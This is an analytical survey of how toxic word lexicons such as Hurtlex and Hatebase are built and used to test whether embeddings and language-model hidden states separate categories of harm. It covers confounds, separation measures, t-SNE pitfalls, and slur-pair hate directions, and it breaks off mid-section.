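# Toxic word lists as probes of language-model embeddings: how categories of harm separate, and what the separation shows

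## Word lists, embeddings and the measures that compare them

A toxic lexicon is a curated list of words that people judge harmful. Website operators use such lists to filter comments, language-model developers use them to clean training text, and researchers use them to study what goes on inside a model. A language model represents words as vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. If the vectors of harmful words lie in a different region from those of harmless words, the model has in some sense learned to distinguish the two.

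In the basic experiment, researchers compare a toxic lexicon with a neutral list of harmless words. They obtain a vector for every word and measure the separation, the degree to which the two sets of vectors occupy different regions. Many lexicons also group their words by category of harm, such as threats, ethnic slurs or sexual terms, so researchers can use the same procedure to test whether the vectors for different categories are separate.

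A gap between the embeddings of harmful and harmless words is hard to explain because the words differ in more than harm. Harmful words have lower valence, meaning people rate them as less pleasant. Many are also rarer, and they appear in different kinds of text. Each of these differences is a confound because it could produce the separation by itself. How much a confound can affect the result depends on who built the lists and how, which vectors the researchers used, and which measure they applied.

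### How toxic lexicons come about

Some lexicons start from one expert's list. The Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled more than 1,000 hurtful Italian words for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. His 17 categories include ethnic slurs, words for disabilities and words for crimes, as well as animals and plants, whose names can be used as insults. Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, turned the list into a machine-readable lexicon in 53 languages. They looked up each word's senses in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, marked the offensive ones by hand, and translated only those. Translating every sense would have added many inoffensive words. For example, one of De Mauro's words is the name of a vegetable and of a station on the Rome Metro, as well as a slur for gay men.

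The marking also showed that such a list has no sharp boundary. Two experts who sorted 200 senses into "not offensive", "neutral" and "offensive" agreed on 87.6% of them. The team then split the neutral class to separate words that insult only by metaphor from words like "criminal", which are negative but not insults. Two other experts using this finer scheme agreed on only 61%. Experiments that treat membership of a lexicon as the correct answer therefore rely on labels that experts can disagree about.

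Other lists are crowdsourced. Hatebase went online in March 2013 with a Wikipedia-like interface where users classified hate terms and recorded where they had seen them, according to the Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* page. Hatebase retired the service in 2022 and keeps the site as an archive. The CMU bad-words list, a file of more than 1,300 terms on Carnegie Mellon University's website, is broader. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) note in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* that its curators concede many people may not find some of the words offensive. One entry is "killer", which is harmless in "killer whale". To find more cases like this, Ramesh and colleagues searched for listed words in the subtitles of 57 children's films rated G, the American film industry's rating for films suitable for all ages.

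A third method starts from a small set of seed words and expands it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, took 1,500 negative words from an existing sentiment lexicon and added 150 abusive words that it lacked. Five paid raters judged each word, and a word counted as abusive only if at least four of them said so, which left 551 of the 1,650. The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over a much larger collection of negative words from Wiktionary. This yielded 2,989 abusive words. Their best-scoring classifier used word vectors among other features. A lexicon built with such a classifier is a poor test of whether word vectors separate abusive words, because the vectors helped to choose the words.

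Word lists can also be expanded through translation or with a language model. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) describes *ToxicDict*, a dictionary of 31,783 words built partly from words that GPT-4o proposed and translated. For the machine-translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022), professional translators adapted an English list to 200 languages and added local terms. The shortest list has 36 entries and the longest 6,078, so apparent differences between languages can easily reflect list length.

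### What the lists mix

The word "toxic" properly describes remarks. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which presents Perspective API, a service that scores comments for moderators, defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service gives separate scores for profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. This definition doesn't apply directly to a word on a list, because the word isn't part of a discussion, so a toxic lexicon can only collect words that often occur in toxic remarks or that raters think belong in them.

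Offensive language and profanity overlap only partly. Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, call an expression offensive if it offends a group of people, regardless of the words it uses. Their example, the claim that women belong in the kitchen, contains no swear word. *No Language Left Behind* notes that vulgar slang is not always toxic, although its toxic word lists consist largely of common profanities, insults, pornographic terms and names of body parts.

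A slur is narrower, since it disparages people as members of a group. According to Global Voices' *Is there any way to predict a genocide?*, Hatebase asked contributors whether a term refers to a specific group or is a generalized insult, and advised that a generalized insult is probably not hate speech. Words for a dangerous topic, such as "bomb" or "fraud", differ from all of these because they are polite, and reporters and judges use them every day. Yet *ToxicDict* puts hate and profanity in one dictionary with gambling, politics, spam and personal information, because its categories come from the content policies of app stores and of OpenAI's moderation service.

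Identity terms such as "Muslim" and "female" are not insults, but they appear often in hateful posts. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* presents a word list called ToxicTrig that separates these terms from possibly offensive names for minorities and from possibly offensive words that refer to no group. Researchers need this kind of division to tell whether a model represents harm or the topics that attract harmful remarks.

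Bassignana and colleagues searched 6,008 Italian tweets about immigrants and ethnic minorities for words from the Hurtlex lexicon. Words related to crime and immoral behavior appeared in 45% of the tweets, and ethnic slurs appeared in 7%. The words for "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" became less frequent as the tweets grew more hateful, aggressive or offensive, while the word for "bastard" became more frequent. An average over the whole lexicon would hide these opposite trends in crime words and swear words.

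Word lists and judgments of whole sentences can also give very different results for the same text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined C4, a large web corpus for training language models. Matching against a word list flagged 0.01% of its documents as toxic, while a classifier applied to each sentence flagged 5.75%. Much of the difference arose because the makers of C4 had already filtered it with a list of bad words, leaving toxicity that such lists do not catch.

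### From a word to a vector

Static word vectors are the older kind of representation. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText learn one fixed list of numbers for each word, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Killer" therefore has the same vector in "killer whale" and "killer arrested", and that vector blends all the word's uses.

A language model starts from something similar and then changes it. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an input embedding for each one in a learned table. This vector, like a static one, does not depend on the surrounding text. The model then passes it through a series of layers. In the notation of *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $j$ is

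$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding and $g$ stands for the layer's computation. Each $h_i^{(j)}$ with $j \geq 1$ is a hidden state. The arguments of $g$ stop at position $i$, so in a model of this type a hidden state reflects the words before it and none of the words after it. "Killer" has the same hidden state before "whale" as before "arrested" if the preceding text is the same. Researchers who feed a model bare words, or who put the word at the start of a sentence, get little of the disambiguation that hidden states can offer.

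Tokenizers split many words into several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to north or east. The usual tokenization method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, so a rare slur is more likely to be split than an everyday word from the neutral list. When a word is split, the researcher has to decide how to combine the vectors of its tokens into one.

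When a word is split into pieces, the most common choice is to use the hidden state of the last piece. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this on the grounds that the meaning of the whole word collects there. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide much of the evidence in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 real words that Llama-2 splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces. In the first layers, the hidden states of the last piece did not distinguish words from nonwords, but by layer 13 a simple classifier could tell them apart with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% with the second-to-last piece, so the signal depends on the word being complete. They also inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt and instructed the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the word 64% of the time. No layer worked for about 23%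 of split words, so the last piece may represent those words poorly.

The input embedding of a word's last piece cannot represent the whole word, because the model has not yet combined the pieces. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that the last token of a string reveals little about the letters of the whole string at the embedding layer, but that it reveals far more within two or three layers. Researchers who use input embeddings therefore have to combine the pieces themselves. Adding them has some support, since *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in most of the six models it tested, the composition of word pieces behaves geometrically like simple addition.

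Some researchers combine the pieces in later layers too, as *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) does with the final layer. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a drug's class could be read from hidden states, and found nearly perfect separation when summing over all tokens of the drug group's name, but much less with single tokens. Two teams using the same model and lexicon could therefore report quite different separations, depending on how they handle the tokens. A sum over four pieces also tends to be a longer vector than a sum over two, so it partly reflects the number of pieces. Averaging avoids most of this problem.

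### Measures of separation

Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two vectors point and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The dot product $x \cdot y$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the words in a lexicon have higher cosines with one another than with the neutral words, the two lists separate under this measure.

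The difference of means condenses the contrast between two lists into one vector. Write $\mu_H$ for the average vector of the harmful words and $\mu_N$ for the average of the neutral ones. Then

$$d = \mu_H - \mu_N$$

gives a direction, a line through the space along which researchers take some property to vary. The projection of a word onto that direction serves as its score:

$$s(x) = \frac{x \cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

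A natural threshold for classifying words by their scores is the score of the point midway between the two means. With that threshold, the rule assigns each word to the list whose mean is closer.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used this recipe to look for a direction for pain in 25 language models. They subtracted the mean hidden state of control sentences from that of sentences about painful situations, then removed the main directions of variation among the control sentences from the result. They scored the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence has a higher projection onto the direction than a randomly chosen control, which is 0.5 by chance. On held-out sentences in natural language, AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the models.

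The team then repeated the procedure with static word vectors, representing each sentence by the average of its words, and still reached separation scores of 0.84 to 0.88. These averages achieve most of the separation even though they ignore word order and context. The hidden states did distinguish the speaker's pain from a third person's, which the static vectors mostly did not. When the pain belonged to a third person instead of the speaker, the average standardized score fell from 0.84 to about −0.07 in the language models, but stayed roughly level or rose in three of the four sets of static vectors. A high separation score alone would not have revealed this difference. A static baseline is an easy way to find out how much of a result needs a language model.

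Nearest-neighbour classification gives a word the majority label among the $k$ labelled words closest to it. Kaplan and colleagues used this method, with $k = 4$, to tell words from nonwords. It does not rely on a direction in the embedding space, so it can succeed where a harm category consists of several scattered clumps that no single line would capture.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on frozen representations, leaving the model itself untouched. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) gives the general form: if $f(x)$ is the model's representation of a text $x$, a probe is a function $g$ that maps $f(x)$ to a property of interest. For a yes-or-no property, a common linear choice is

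$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f(x) + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The vector $w$ is again a direction, but it need not resemble the difference of means. Training gives weight to any feature that helps sort the examples, whether or not that feature relates to harm.

This flexibility makes it easy to read too much into a probe's accuracy. Hidden states often have thousands of entries, and if a list has fewer words than the vectors have entries, a linear probe can almost always fit it perfectly, even with random labels. Accuracy is therefore informative only on words left out of the probe's training. Researchers can also use a control task, training a second probe on arbitrary labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports this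 difference as selectivity. These checks matter for word lists because *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the identity of a token is easy to read from the earliest layers, so a probe on those layers may recognize only particular words.

### Why a t-SNE picture is not enough

Reports on harm categories often include a scatter plot with one colour per category, usually drawn with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions. *HarmProfile* (2026), for instance, plots harmful texts from several models across 15 categories. It reports that most categories form coherent clusters and takes this as a sign that the embedding captures meaning and not just shared vocabulary.

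Such a plot cannot support much weight. For each pair of points, t-SNE first converts distance into an affinity:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves dots on the page until the affinities between them, computed by a similar formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

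Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE picture unchanged, because the numerator and every term of the denominator are multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. But the clusters become much weaker. If points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, adding 100 to each squared distance makes these distances 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score, $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster. Here it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this invariance to prove that any clustered dataset has impostors, which are datasets with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same t-SNE pictures. They built one for a standard genetics dataset of 2,638 cells, and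 the two plots were hard to tell apart.

*T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of the opposite error, in which data has clear clusters that t-SNE plots fail to show at any setting. The plots can still suggest ideas, but using them to confirm ideas is a problem, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found this use to be frequent in the sciences.

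Measuring in the original space avoids this problem. Elsafoury and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of Hurtlex categories, then ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the full vectors, with 30% of the words held out for testing. The classifier shows whether words of a category lie next to one another, but not how wide the gap between categories is. Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves the order of neighbours unchanged, so the classifier would score the same on the real data and on an impostor altered in this way. Measuring the gap requires a measure of distance, such as the silhouette score. Neither method can show whether the texts in a cluster share a meaning or only a vocabulary, a distinction on which the inference in *HarmProfile* depends.

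### A worked example

The measured separation between harmful and neutral words can depend heavily on which neutral words are chosen, as an invented two-dimensional space shows. The first axis represents unpleasantness and the second represents rarity. The harmful list has two slurs and two words for violence. The neutral list could contain either pleasant words or unpleasant but harmless ones, which might include "mould" and "traffic jam".

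The harmful words have the mean (0.85, 0.5), the pleasant words (−0.85, 0.15) and the unpleasant harmless words (0.55, 0.15). Subtracting the pleasant mean from the harmful mean gives the direction (1.7, 0.35), and subtracting the unpleasant harmless mean from it gives (0.3, 0.35). The table shows the dot product of each word with both directions. Dividing each column by the length of its direction would rescale the values without moving any word across the threshold.

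| Word | Position | Harm minus pleasant | Harm minus unpleasant-harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur 1 | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.810 | 0.550 |
| Slur 2 | (0.8, 0.9) | 1.675 | 0.555 |
| Violence 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.600 | 0.340 |
| Violence 2 | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.395 | 0.275 |
| Unpleasant, harmless 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.090 | 0.250 |
| Unpleasant, harmless 2 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.885 | 0.185 |
| Pleasant 1 | (−0.8, 0.1) | −1.325 | −0.205 |
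| Pleasant 2 | (−0.9, 0.2) | −1.460 | −0.200 |
| Threshold at the midpoint | | 0.114 | 0.324 |

The first direction separates the harmful words from the pleasant ones perfectly and with a wide margin. Almost all its weight is on unpleasantness, because that is the main difference between the two lists. It therefore also places both unpleasant harmless words far above the threshold and misclassifies them as harmful. A researcher who tested only the original two lists might wrongly report it as a harm direction.

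When the neutral list consists of unpleasant harmless words, the subtraction removes much of that difference, and rarity makes up the larger part of what remains. The slurs, which are rare, score high. The second violence word is common, scores 0.275, and is classed as harmless. A word with no emotional charge but the highest rarity, at (0, 1), would score 0.35 and be classed as harmful.

Other measures give different results on the same points. By cosine similarity, the first slur is closer to the first unpleasant harmless word (0.92) than to the second violence word (0.82). A linear probe with the widest margin between the harmful and the unpleasant harmless words would have its boundary at an unpleasantness of 0.7. It would classify all six words correctly by unpleasantness alone, ignoring rarity.

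Two of these comparisons produced perfect separation, even though no axis of this space represents harm. The neutral list partly determines what a direction measures, because subtraction leaves only what differs between the two lists. A neutral list with the same average unpleasantness and rarity as the harmful one, at (0.85, 0.5), would have left a difference of zero, which is the correct result for a space with no harm axis.

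Real vectors have far more than two properties to match, and nobody knows them all in advance, so Tagliabue and colleagues chose five groups of control sentences that each share something with the pain sentences. Four describe fear, negative emotion, bad events, and bodily sensation without pain. The fifth consists of plain statements, which share only the sentence form. The researchers later added sentences about injuries that do not hurt. In all 25 models, these scored below the painful sentences but above every other control, so the direction still partly reflected injury as well as pain.

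## Eleven categories of hurtful words in five sets of word vectors

In 2022, Elsafoury and colleagues tested whether words from the same category of harm lie close together. They used eleven categories from the Hurtlex lexicon and compared harmful words only with one another, without a neutral list. This remains the most direct test of whether a lexicon's harm categories separate from one another.

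The researchers used five published sets of static word vectors because they expected the training text to affect the results. In the vectors made from Google News and Wikipedia, the five words closest to "queer" are neutral terms such as "LGBT" and "lesbian". In the vectors made from Twitter, Urban Dictionary and the message boards 4chan and 8chan, the closest words include slurs for gay men.

### The words and the classifier

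The lexicon contains 8,228 words and expressions in 17 categories. Bassignana and colleagues released it, but Elsafoury and colleagues credit it to an unrelated study of clinical text. It has a conservative version, which translates only the offensive senses of each word, and an inclusive version, which adds metaphorical insults and words that are merely negative. Elsafoury and colleagues do not say which version they used. The choice probably matters most for the crime category, since many crime words are negative without being insults.

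The team kept the 11 categories that matched the kinds of abuse in their other datasets. They left out place names, occupations, moral defects, the deadly sins, plants and animals. These groups contain many ordinary words, so the remaining categories are further from everyday language than the full lexicon.

Next, the team removed every word that belonged to more than one category, which left 5,963. They held out 30% of these words for testing, keeping the proportions of the categories the same, and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the category of each from the other 70%. They scored each category by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of words assigned to the category that belong there, with recall $R$, the share of the category's words that the classifier finds:

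$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

### The five sets of vectors

The sets differ in much more than their source text. The table combines details from three papers: *SOS* (Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), a companion study of bias in word vectors; *4chan & 8chan embeddings* (Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw, 2020); and *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications* (Wilson, Magdy and colleagues).

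| Vectors | Training text | Amount | Method | Entries per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | News articles | 100 billion words | word2vec | 300 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia and Gigaword, a news archive | 6 billion tokens | GloVe | 200 |
| Twitter | Two billion tweets | 27 billion tokens | GloVe | 200 |
| 4chan/8chan | Posts on the sites' political boards | 30 million messages | word2vec | 150 |
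| Urban Dictionary | Entries in a crowdsourced slang dictionary | 200 million tokens | fastText | 300 |

Urban Dictionary is the smallest of the sources with token counts in the table, and its text is unusual because it explains words as well as using them. Wilson and colleagues turned each entry into a paragraph containing the headword, its definition, examples and tags. A slur therefore often appears close to a description of the people it targets, which could help give slurs for the same group similar vectors.

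### Which categories grouped best

The best set of vectors differed by category. The table also gives each category's share of De Mauro's original list, as a rough guide to the category's size.

| Category | Share of De Mauro's list | Best-scoring vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic slurs | 3.9% | Urban Dictionary |
| Words related to homosexuality | 2.8% | Urban Dictionary |
| Words related to prostitution | 5.0% | Urban Dictionary |
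| Female genitalia | 2.8% | Urban Dictionary |
| Male genitalia | 7.1% | Urban Dictionary |
| Cognitive disabilities | 6.0% | Urban Dictionary |
| Physical disabilities | 2.1% | Urban Dictionary |
| Derogatory words | 26.7% | Urban Dictionary, by a small margin |
| Crime and immoral conduct | 3.3% | Google News |
| Descriptive words with negative connotations | 7.3% | Google News |
| Social and economic disadvantage | 1.5% | Wikipedia and Twitter |

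The team published the F1 scores only as a bar chart, so the ranking is more reliable than any value read off the bars. The chart's axis ends at 0.9, so no category grouped perfectly in any of the five sets of vectors.

Elsafoury and colleagues suggest that Urban Dictionary did well on slurs, sexual terms and disability terms because many of its entries insult women and minorities, and that Google News did well on crime words because newspapers report crimes. Both explanations are plausible, but the results for the other vector sets don't fully fit them. The Wikipedia vectors were also trained partly on news but did not come first for crime, and the 4chan and 8chan vectors did not come first in any category, even though their training text was full of slurs.

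Voué and colleagues offer a possible reason for the weak result from 4chan and 8chan. They observed that a slur for Black people and a slur for gay men often occur in similar sentences on these boards, but seldom do on other social media. Words that share contexts get similar vectors, so indiscriminate abuse could make ethnic slurs harder to separate from words related to homosexuality. However, the words they found closest to the slur for Black people were mostly other slurs for Black people.

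The five sets differed significantly on a Friedman test, which compares several methods on the same items. In follow-up Wilcoxon tests on pairs of sets, Urban Dictionary and Google News each scored significantly higher than Wikipedia and 4chan/8chan across all categories. Urban Dictionary, Google News and Twitter did not differ significantly from one another.

These tests do not support the paper's broader conclusion that vectors from social media are better at categorizing offensive words. The best social-media set did not significantly beat the news vectors, and the news vectors significantly beat one of the social-media sets. The tests are also hard to interpret, because the team describes comparing the F1 scores "of each data item", but F1 is calculated over a set of predictions and has no ordinary meaning for a single word.

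### Harm or topic

The simplest alternative explanation is that the words cluster by topic. Words for genitalia share a subject, as do words for crimes and words for ethnic groups, so a classifier could separate these categories without any information about harm, just as it could separate words for fruit from words for furniture.

Wilson and colleagues tested the Urban Dictionary and Google News vectors on harmless words. They used an algorithm to cluster the words by their vectors, then measured purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. On 402 nouns from the web, purity was 0.60 for Urban Dictionary and 0.65 for Google News. On 200 concrete nouns, it was 0.78 and about 0.80. The two sets that did best on Hurtlex are therefore also good at grouping ordinary words, which may be enough to explain their success with insults.

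Including neutral words on the same topics would have made the test more informative. If medical terms for body parts fell among the vulgar ones, or the ordinary names of ethnic groups fell among the slurs, the clusters would reflect topic. If the harmful words clustered separately from the neutral ones within each topic, that would be better evidence that the vectors distinguish harm.

The *SOS* study shows that inoffensive words can lie close to profanity. Elsafoury and colleagues averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and measured how close inoffensive words for social groups were to that average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 4chan and 8chan vectors, words such as "woman" and "daughter" averaged 0.88, compared with 0.70 for words such as "man" and "son". In the Google News vectors, the averages were 0.29 and 0.21.

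### How the design affects the scores

Removing words with several categories makes separation easier, because these words are the most likely to lie between clusters. The F1 scores therefore probably overstate how well the full lexicon would separate. Many words may have been removed. Only about 5% of the entries in De Mauro's list were repeats (1,138 entries for 1,082 different items), but the number of English words fell by 28%, from 8,228 to 5,963. Part of this loss may come from the six unused categories.

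Synonyms could also raise the scores. Bassignana and colleagues translated each offensive sense by collecting all the words BabelNet lists for it, so several synonyms could enter the same category. A random split then puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier can correctly label a test word that lies near its synonym in the training set, even if the rest of the category is scattered across the space.

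Unequal category sizes also make the scores harder to interpret. Derogatory words make up 39% of the entries in the eleven categories of De Mauro's list. If the English lexicon has similar proportions, a rule that called every word derogatory would have a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.56 without using the vectors. This may be one reason all five sets of vectors scored about the same on that category. By the same estimate, only about 40 of the roughly 1,789 test words concern social and economic disadvantage, so a few words could decide which vectors score highest on that category.

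The sets also cover different words. The Google News set has a vocabulary of 3 million and the basic Urban Dictionary set 540,000, but Wilson and colleagues found no Google News vector for "yeet", a slang word that the Urban Dictionary set includes. Elsafoury and colleagues do not report how many Hurtlex words each set contained or how they handled the missing ones. If they dropped the missing words, the five scores are based on different test words. If they gave them all the same placeholder vector, the classifier could not tell those words apart.

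The five sets differ in training method and vector length as well as training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. The team acknowledges that training one method on every source would show that effect more directly, but they chose published vectors because other researchers already use them. The results can help someone choose among these five sets, but they are weaker evidence that slang dictionaries or newspapers produce particular clusters.

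### Grouping words and detecting abuse

Good grouping might still be useful if it helped a system recognize the matching kind of abuse. Elsafoury and colleagues tested this on five datasets: three sets of tweets, labelled for racism, for sexism, and for hate against immigrants and women; online comments labelled as insults; and Wikipedia discussion comments labelled as toxic. They gave each set of vectors to a neural network that processes text in both directions, and kept the vectors fixed while the network learned to detect abuse. Then they sorted the test items by the Hurtlex categories of the words in them.

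The vectors that grouped a category best were not consistently the best at detecting abuse containing its words. For ethnic slurs, the published F1 scores fit the prediction that better grouping improves detection, averaging 0.63 over the five datasets with Urban Dictionary vectors and 0.48 with Google News. The scores for crime words don't fit it, averaging 0.52 with Google News and 0.57 with Wikipedia. The team found no significant difference among the five sets of vectors for any category. The two sets that were worst at grouping overall each had the highest average score on one dataset: 4chan/8chan on insults and Wikipedia on sexist tweets.

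This null result is weak evidence that grouping and detection are unrelated. Each category had only five datasets to compare, and most appeared in few items. In the insult dataset, four sets of vectors scored a perfect 1 on comments with negative descriptive words, while the fifth scored 0.44. In the racism dataset, all five scored 0 on tweets with words for female genitalia. Such extreme scores suggest that some categories had only a handful of examples. The team called for larger datasets.

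Depending on the dataset, 40% to 66% of the items contained no Hurtlex word. The datasets include harmless items, and abuse makes up as little as 6% of the Wikipedia comments, so these percentages don't measure how much abuse the lexicon misses. But the team found offensive remarks without profanity among the items with no Hurtlex word. On racism tweets with no Hurtlex word, the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.69, so they must have used other features of the text.

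### Later work on language models

No one appears to have repeated the Hurtlex test on a current language model. Elsafoury's doctoral thesis, *Darkness Cannot Drive Out Darkness* (2023), presents the experiment again with the same static vectors. She also studied language models such as BERT, but measured their social biases and how well they detect hate speech. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) likewise concerns the association of identity groups with profanity. In the *HarmProfile* plot, hate and sexual content form tight clusters while fraud and illicit activity partly overlap, but each point is a whole text rather than a word.

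Repeating the experiment would need static vectors as a baseline, as in the search for a pain direction. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also ran that baseline on the pain sentences and reports that simpler measures of surface wording did worse, with an AUC of at most 0.73.

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) report the closest later experiment in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*. They sorted the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, into 200 clusters without using labels, and judged 67 of the clusters to be clear examples of grouping by meaning. One contains "massacre", "terrorism" and "harassment". Another contains "sexual", "women" and "feminist", which fits grouping by topic better than grouping by harm. Spelling and grammar also shaped the clusters. Capitalized "Violence", "Terror" and "Chaos" are in a different cluster from lower-case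 "violence", and many clusters contain only one part of speech. Grammar could also affect Hurtlex, since its slurs are mostly nouns and its descriptive words are probably mostly adjectives.

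## A hate dimension built from fifteen pairs of slurs and neutral terms

The Hurtlex experiment could not separate harm from topic because it had no neutral words on the same topics as the insults. Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2023), in *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection*, paired fifteen slurs with neutral terms for the same groups. They subtracted the vector of each neutral term from that of its slur, averaged the fifteen differences to get a direction for hate, and scored other words by their projection onto it. The method distinguished slurs from neutral group names with 90% accuracy, but on nouns of all kinds it did worse than labeling every word neutral.

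### Why pairs help

Many theorists hold that every slur has a neutral counterpart, a term that names the same group without insulting it. *Inflammatory Language* gives an example from the Harry Potter novels, where "mudblood" is a slur for a muggle-born wizard. Saying that Hermione is not a mudblood is as offensive as saying that she is one, so the offence seems to come from the word rather than the claim.

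If a slur and its counterpart name the same group, subtracting one vector from the other should cancel the group. In simplified form, the vectors of the slur $s_i$ and the neutral term $n_i$ in pair $i$ are

$$s_i = g_i + h + e_i, \qquad n_i = g_i + e_i'$$

Here $g_i$ is the group that both terms name, $h$ is whatever slurs share and their neutral counterparts lack, and $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are what is specific to each word. Subtracting one term from the other cancels $g_i$ and leaves $h + e_i - e_i'$. Averaging this difference over many pairs shrinks the word-specific part and leaves roughly $h$. If slurs were compared with names of furniture instead, the result would also include the difference between people and furniture.

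The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}(s_i - n_i) = \mu_S - \mu_N$$

This is the difference of means, so pairing the terms differently would not change it. Pairing helps only because it forces the neutral list to cover the same groups as the slurs, in the same proportions. It does not remove other differences between slurs and neutral terms, all of which end up in $h$.

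### Where the method comes from

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", to find a gender direction in the Google News word vectors. They took the difference between the vectors in each pair and computed the principal components, the directions along which these differences vary most. The first component explained far more of the variation than any other, so they used it as the gender direction. They also warned that the differences are not parallel in practice, partly because some words have several meanings. "Man", for example, can also be an exclamation or a verb.

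In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) replaced the principal component with a plain average of the differences, as Hoeken and colleagues later did. Kozlowski and colleagues built directions for gender, class and race from six to ten pairs each, which worked better than any single pair. To check the directions, they asked 398 people to rate 59 everyday items, for example on how masculine a steak is. With the Google News vectors, projections correlated with the ratings at 0.88 for gender and 0.70 for race. With vectors trained on books, the correlation for race was only 0.17, so how well the method works depends on the property and the training text.

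The method depends on subtraction. *Semantic projection* (2018) compared projections with human ratings for 52 category-feature combinations and found a median correlation of 0.47 when the direction ran between two opposite poles. The median was 0.18 with the "more" pole alone and zero with the "less" pole alone.

### From 1,565 terms to fifteen pairs

Hoeken and colleagues started with the 1,565 English terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon. They kept a term if it refers to a social group, is hateful in any use, and has a neutral counterpart. They looked for counterparts in Hatebase, Wiktionary and other dictionaries, and aimed to follow the American Psychological Association's guidelines for bias-free language. This left 617 pairs.

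Only about 70 of these pairs occurred at least ten times in the team's dataset of Reddit comments, so the method leaves out most slurs. The team chose 15 of the 70, each with a slur that targets a different group. Three pairs concern ethnicity, three nationality, three gender, two religion, two race, one class and one politics.

The slurs and their neutral counterparts differ in more than hate. Every slur is a single word, while nine of the counterparts are two-word phrases, and eight of those contain "people" or "person". The direction therefore points partly away from the word "people". The two sides also differ in formality, or register. *Meaning Pluralism, Sociolinguistic Register and Slurring Words* argues that register is part of what sets slurs apart, since they are impolite and usually slang and vulgar. Counterparts chosen to satisfy a style guide tend to be formal, so the direction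 may partly run from formal language to slang.

Philosophers also dispute whether the two terms in a pair name the same group. Hoeken and colleagues cite Falbo's *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said* for the premise that they do. Falbo calls this premise widespread but lists slurs that do not seem to fit it. One of these, a term for poor, uneducated people in the rural American South, is among the fifteen slurs and is paired with "rural people", a much larger group.

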